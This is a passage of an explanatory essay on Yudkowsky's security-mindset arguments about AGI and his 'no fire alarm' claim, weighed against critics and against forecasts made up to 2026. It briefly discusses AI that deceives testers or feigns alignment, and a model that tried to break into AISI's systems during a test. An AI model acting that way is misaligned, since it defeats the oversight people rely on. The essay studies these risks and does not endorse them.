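Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue to describe a conversation of his own. He had proposed measuring how fast an AGI was improving, so that it could not think too much overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. If the code suspends the system after a fixed amount of improvement until a programmer checks the results, it doesn't matter whether that improvement takes a year or a millisecond.

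He drew two rules from this. The first is to allow only approved actions instead of forbidding bad ones. A list of forbidden actions only works if it covers every bad action, because an optimiser will turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. It also relies on an operator to object in time, whereas an AI that has to wait for approval is safe even if the operator is away.

The second rule is never to run a search that would hurt you if it succeeded. Suppose an AI would take over the world if it could, and its makers feel safe because it can't. They have written a program that looks for ways to harm them, and they are counting on it to find none. On Arbital, Yudkowsky turned this into a test of whether the AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. He compared a design that fails this test to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up, a bug NASA would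 fix without asking whether they ever would.

These rules limit an AI's usefulness, because someone has to approve each new kind of action, and an AI is most useful when it does things its operators haven't thought of. The second rule is even harder to follow, because it requires developers to know what an AI would do with powers it doesn't have. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet do the exercise for AGI. He tried to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a factual claim about how training works, but said his version still contained too much language about what he wanted.

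### One strong wall or several weak ones

Coral wants a main defence that works by itself, with the others as fallbacks. An amateur might invent 20 codes and apply them one after another, expecting at least one to hold. Coral predicts that America's National Security Agency would give the result to an intern, who would break it in an afternoon. Extra machinery can even make a system less secure. Arbital recounts that in 1926 the designers of the German Enigma machine added a wheel that sent each letter back through the others a second time. Although this seemed to add scrambling, it prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

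Yudkowsky held that the main defence must be to build an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. A bunker rigged with explosives might be a sensible precaution in case that fails, but he did not think people could outwit something far smarter than themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead recommends layered defences, in which each safeguard may catch what another misses. If three safeguards each stop 90% of failures and fail independently, together they let through one in 1,000. The seven keys did not meet this condition of independence. Tests of an AI might not meet it either, because an AI that can tell when people are watching might get past several kinds of test with the same trick.

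Coral accepts extra layers of defense, so the two positions differ mainly over what to do when there is no main defense. AI developers have none, because nobody has a method that reliably produces an AI with no wish to do harm. Layers are the best they can build today. Coral's warning still applies to how developers count those layers, because ten safeguards that share a weakness protect little better than one.

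### Why an adviser is not enough

In MIRI's sequel, Amber has invested in a company that has $100 million to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worries that people might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Amber wants Coral to give him some tips.

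Coral thinks relying on an adviser is hopeless, because the adviser has to win an argument every time a precaution has a drawback and will soon run out of influence. A project this new needs experienced security people with real authority, including a cofounder. A leader without the skill also can't tell who has it, and will probably hire somebody who only talks impressively about risk.

Practitioners' experience is less bleak. One commenter on the sequel described a medical equipment company that made a loyal in-house developer its head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences until he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. The commenter said that people in the same role at another company got tired of having no political influence and left. *Security Mindset*, an account of lessons from more than 20 years of software security failures, reports that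 most engineers found the mindset difficult to acquire, but that one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved the team's chances. So people with less power than a cofounder can make ordinary software safer. Coral could reply that those teams had established practices to copy and that the first AGI project will have none.

Amber then pleads that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Suppose the odds against Mr. Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice makes success five times as likely. The odds against him become 200,000 to 1, and his chance rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. For a project with a 15% chance, the same advice changes the odds from 15 to 85 to 75 to 85, a chance of about 47%. Coral would put the effort into that project because its chance rises by 32 percentage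 points, while Mr. Topaz's barely changes.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the million-to-one odds. A commenter on MIRI's sequel asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once, and argued that doubting your own model is also part of security mindset. The commenter cited PayPal as a counterexample, since it succeeded largely by fighting fraud its founders had not expected. If the odds against Mr. Topaz were 20 to 1, the same advice would raise his chance from about 5% to 20%, and Coral should take the meeting.

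### What caution costs

Coral estimates that building a new system securely takes at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less, than building it carelessly with the same people and tools. A one-year project would therefore take at least 18 months, and a six-year project at least eight years. Coral calls even this estimate very optimistic. Amber hopes that careful teams might work so cleanly that they finish first, but anyone could make a fast, careful method faster by leaving out the care.

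A commenter on MIRI's sequel who had worked in fraud prevention thought that lax security is often a reasonable choice. Banks lose some money to fraud each year, accept this as a small cost, and decline to buy the elaborate protection that experts recommend. Coral largely agrees, saying that if nothing important is destroyed when a program fails, its makers may as well fix bugs as they appear. The bank's reasoning works because its losses are limited and it can repay its customers. Anyone who applies this reasoning to AGI has to argue that the losses there would be limited too.

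A critic on Arbital made a better objection, arguing that safety researchers are choosing which kind of failure to work on first, rather than choosing between extra work and failure. Some methods of controlling AI will fail because they make a system 100 times as expensive to run, so nobody will use them. Others have flaws that only a very capable AI would expose. The critic preferred to find practical methods first and then make them secure, and guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. Yudkowsky would have to reply that there won't be time for the second step, but the critic found his arguments for such rapid progress implausible.

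### Does AI have an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with computer security altogether. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research will be difficult or valuable, since most fields are not like computer security. His main point was that nothing in the training process is trying to outwit the developers. A misaligned AI would be an adversary, and security mindset would then be appropriate, but the developers' task is to avoid producing one.

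*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* adds that machine learning tolerates changes that security and rocketry do not. Researchers can double a model's size or swap one model for another and the system generally still works, whereas a rocket would explode if you doubled its fuel in flight.

Yudkowsky agreed that the aim is to never face an adversary. His argument rests on search, and training is a search through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well. In the discussion on Arbital, a critic distinguished two worries. Developers may get what they asked for and regret it, as with the smiles, or they may ask for one thing and get a system that pursues another. The critic accepted that both are problems but didn't see why the second resembles computer security. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently advanced system of the second kind may pretend to be what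 its makers wanted, so they would have to check it as a cryptographer checks a code, by writing down their reasoning and inviting others to attack it.

Pope is right about how training starts, and Yudkowsky is right about where it may end. The model that tried to break into AISI's systems during an impossible test had no enemy in training, but it still looked for a way past the limits of its task. How much of computer security applies to AI depends on how often training produces systems like that, which experiments will have to determine. The fact that today's models tolerate rough treatment is little evidence about that frequency, because a model can work well by every ordinary measure and still have a fault that only a search would find.

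The comparison therefore can't show by itself that advanced AI is dangerous. People have reason to approach AI this way only if they already accept that goals are hard to specify and that a capable AI might pursue the wrong ones. Yudkowsky's own history fits this. A commenter on MIRI's sequel recalled that Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the institute, under an earlier name, to build a self-improving AI without regard for safety.

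## The fire alarm: whether a clear signal would come before AGI

Coral wanted a security expert among a project's founders because safety is hard to add later. For AGI, that means starting before anyone knows when it will arrive. A common objection in 2017 was that AGI was too far away for useful safety work. Yudkowsky responded in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that people who plan to start later must be waiting for some event to signal that it is time, and that no such event will come.

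### The smoke-filled room

The essay opens with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. 75% of the students sitting alone reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three students with no actors, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of those groups, according to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting smoke and ignored one another, at least one of them should report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

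Yudkowsky thought people hesitate when they see smoke because nobody wants to look frightened over nothing. Each person stays calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people staying calm. They tell themselves they aren't sure there is a fire, but he thought they were misreading their own feelings. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, and he couldn't remember a single alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when an alarm rings. He concluded that an alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Once it rings, people know that nobody will think them silly for leaving.

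Later experiments support what Yudkowsky wrote about other people's influence better than what he wrote about alarms. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), Kinateder and Warren used a fire alarm instead of smoke and tested half their participants in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy. When people were alone, 26 of 50 left. Beside someone who walked out, 38 of 50 left, and beside someone who ignored the alarm, only 9 of 50 did. Most of that last group stayed even though the siren was loud, strobe lights flashed, and only a fifth of the people in the real room thought the alarm was part of the experiment. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, bus passengers stayed in their seats through both smoke and a siren. The first of them left only after a voice told them to go to the nearest exit.

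*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that bystanders make a person less likely to help, but that the effect is weaker when the situation looks dangerous. The Psychologist describes one experiment in which a man turned violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who had company. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. So people's doubts are partly sincere, since embarrassment mostly stops holding them back once the danger is plain. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on the evidence about AGI never being that plain.

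### Five reasons not to wait

His first reason applies even if AGI is far away. In an example he borrowed from Stuart Russell, astronomers spot aliens who will land in thirty years, and people start thinking about it the same day. Yudkowsky said that anyone with good grounds for waiting would have a schedule of what to begin and when, and that people without one are just procrastinating.

He also argued that experts are bad at judging when a technology will arrive, even when they are about to build it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky claimed that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, though he didn't claim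 that "fifty years" is always wrong.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, looked into these stories, which the philosopher Toby Ord also uses. The only source for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, so it may have been a moment of frustration, or the story may have been embellished over time. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%, an estimate that the later success does not disprove. In a third story, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning, partly because Rutherford's remark had annoyed him.

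Aird's more serious objection is about how the examples were chosen. Anyone who looks for a few famous blunders will find them, whether experts are right 1% of the time or 99%. A commenter replied that Fermi's 10% helps Yudkowsky, because if experts call a 10% chance "remote", listeners can't learn much from their public statements. That seems right, and the stories do show that the best-informed people can be badly wrong at the last moment. But a handful of selected cases can't support the essay's claim that this happens "very often".

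One reader of the essay offered a better argument than any of the stories. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20 before every roll, including the last. If breakthroughs arrive like this, a forecaster can reasonably say "twenty more" every time. The estimate would never shrink as the event approached, so anyone waiting for it to shrink before starting work would wait too long.

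Yudkowsky's third reason was that progress depends on the people who know the most, while most people judge it by their own knowledge. When Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project probably still thought such a reactor was fifty years away. Aird points out that the reactor project was a wartime secret and that AI research was far more open.

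Yudkowsky's fourth point concerned tools. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier never feel the work getting easier, because companies pay them to work on whatever is still hard. AI will feel difficult to them until AGI arrives, so they can't use that feeling to judge how far away it is.

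Finally, he thought that confident forecasts of a distant AGI were not based on any model of progress. At one conference, nearly everyone on a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, the panel offered two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, what is too large?" The best programs then scored between 50% and 60%, and the panellist who gave this answer was confident that none would reach 80% or 90%.

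A few months later a program reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky suggested that the panellist might be getting nervous. But the forecast seems to have held. The two years ended around the end of 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI announced the following February, scored 71%, against about 92% for people. These figures come from a comment on the forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni*. So at least one panellist could forecast two years ahead. The other panellists' silence is still awkward for them, because anyone who knows what AI won't be able to do within thirty years should be able to name a few things it won't be able to do within two years.

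Yudkowsky's other evidence was a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences. When the survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A random subset was asked the same question about every task instead, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for tasks should not be earlier than the date for occupations. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated especially late, and readers of the essay suggested that they may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on the wording are not very reliable.

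### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky argued against the hope that people will behave sensibly once the danger is closer, proposing a "law of continued failure". In his example, a country protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers that it stores unencrypted. It won't fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, because a country competent enough to fix it would never have set things up that way. Similarly, he argued, people who shrug at aliens landing in thirty years will still be saying silly things when the aliens are five years away.

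Yudkowsky had noticed that MIRI donors who gave last year tended to give again, while those who had planned to give "next year" had often put it off for another year. He suggested that anyone who meant to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could think of, and publish it however bad it was.

Yudkowsky also offered a test for people who think AGI is too uncertain to act on. He asked them to imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate of when it will arrive and agrees about what to do at that point. If acting now feels much easier in that case, he argued, something other than the estimate was holding them back.

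### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms. Grace (2021) collects examples of people ignoring them in airports, hospitals and subway stations, and suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting those who can't see the fire. People who do file out of a school or a dormitory often leave because someone in authority will be angry if they stay.

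Grace agrees that shame makes people less cautious than they should be, but she expects it to slow them down rather than paralyse them. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, someone else gets up to look, and concern grows. She gives examples in which this seems to have worked. A few scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and their concern spread until it led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed them to the end. Some people were already investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed their theory in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed.

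One commenter replied that Grace had proved only half of what she needed. Natural alarms may be rare, the commenter argued, but that is the problem, because people respond badly without them. The commenter cited COVID-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming. These examples are as hand-picked as Yudkowsky's inventors and Grace's successes. Together, the commenter's and Grace's examples show that societies sometimes act in time without an alarm and sometimes don't, which is enough to refute the idea that waiting for an alarm is the only alternative to acting now.

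Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Yudkowsky looked for a development in AI that would convince everyone by itself, but a siren works only because people decided beforehand what it would mean. People who write the rules long before an emergency don't look frightened, so shame affects them less. Grace proposes, half seriously, sirens that sound when developers reach GPT-7 and don't stop until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone offer a more sober way to identify early warning signs of major progress in AI.

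The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had already proposed some signs in a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. They were an AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic. Until these signs began to appear, he thought, worrying about superintelligence was a distraction, and once they did there would be "ample time" to design off switches.

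The *Response to Oren Etzioni* largely accepts his "canaries", the signs that AGI is close, but objects to waiting for them before preparing. If an AI that can do a doctor's whole job means that AGI is close, then waiting for one leaves the least time for the hardest work. The reply compares Etzioni's plan to refusing to fund pandemic preparation until a local epidemic has started. Etzioni publicly named his signs, which Yudkowsky had said nobody does. But his whole case for waiting depends on there being enough time left after the signs appear, and he gave no reason to believe there would be.

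### How the predictions had fared by late 2026

Yudkowsky was right that people would go on disagreeing about timing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's milestone sounds harder, so the disagreement is probably larger than the gap between the dates, though the institute's panel answered in April and May and may have changed their forecasts since. Research groups disagree just as much.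 In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, and argues against a rival team that sees AI as a normal technology.

Yudkowsky also expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. Patel fits that prediction less well. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed that forecast largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Evidence can clearly change people's forecasts, even if it doesn't bring them all to agree.

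Some people think they have already heard an alarm. One of the essay's readers had listed a computer victory at Go among the things you see before the end, and became much more worried when AlphaGo won. A later LessWrong post treated the signs as already clear and asked who was supposed to pull the alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* takes the opposite view. It lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as once-proposed milestones that AI has passed without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but the following spring the median expert forecast for AGI was still 2050.

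Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that leading researchers would believe in AGI once an AI seemed smart in conversation, and that such an AI would already be an AGI. A reader later asked in the comments whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI, since it seemed pretty smart to talk to. Few people thought it was. Good conversation turned out to be one more arguable sign, so his example was wrong, but this supports his main claim that no clear signal would come before AGI.

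His prediction about embarrassment has held up much less well. He imagined that when AGI was almost complete, the heads of major AI laboratories would still be writing articles saying it was foolish to worry that AGI might destroy all life on Earth. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that September, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December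 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the call.

Yudkowsky could reply that he allowed for this. He wrote that very soon before the end, the signs might become blatant enough to make it respectable to say that AGI was ten years away. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the statements of 2023 may count as having come very soon before the end. But he did not expect the most prominent people in the field to be among the first to say it, and nobody needed an unmistakable sign before saying it. Concern spread much as Grace said it does: some people risked their reputations, which made it easier for others to follow.

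The law of continued failure is harder to judge. Amodei set out a detailed plan in November, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The companies whose leaders want a slowdown are still building more capable models, though Anthropic has delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. These leaders have already said in public that they are worried, so embarrassment can't be what keeps them going. A company that stops alone may fall behind, and an alarm that everyone heard would not change that unless it also gave the companies a reason to trust one another to stop.
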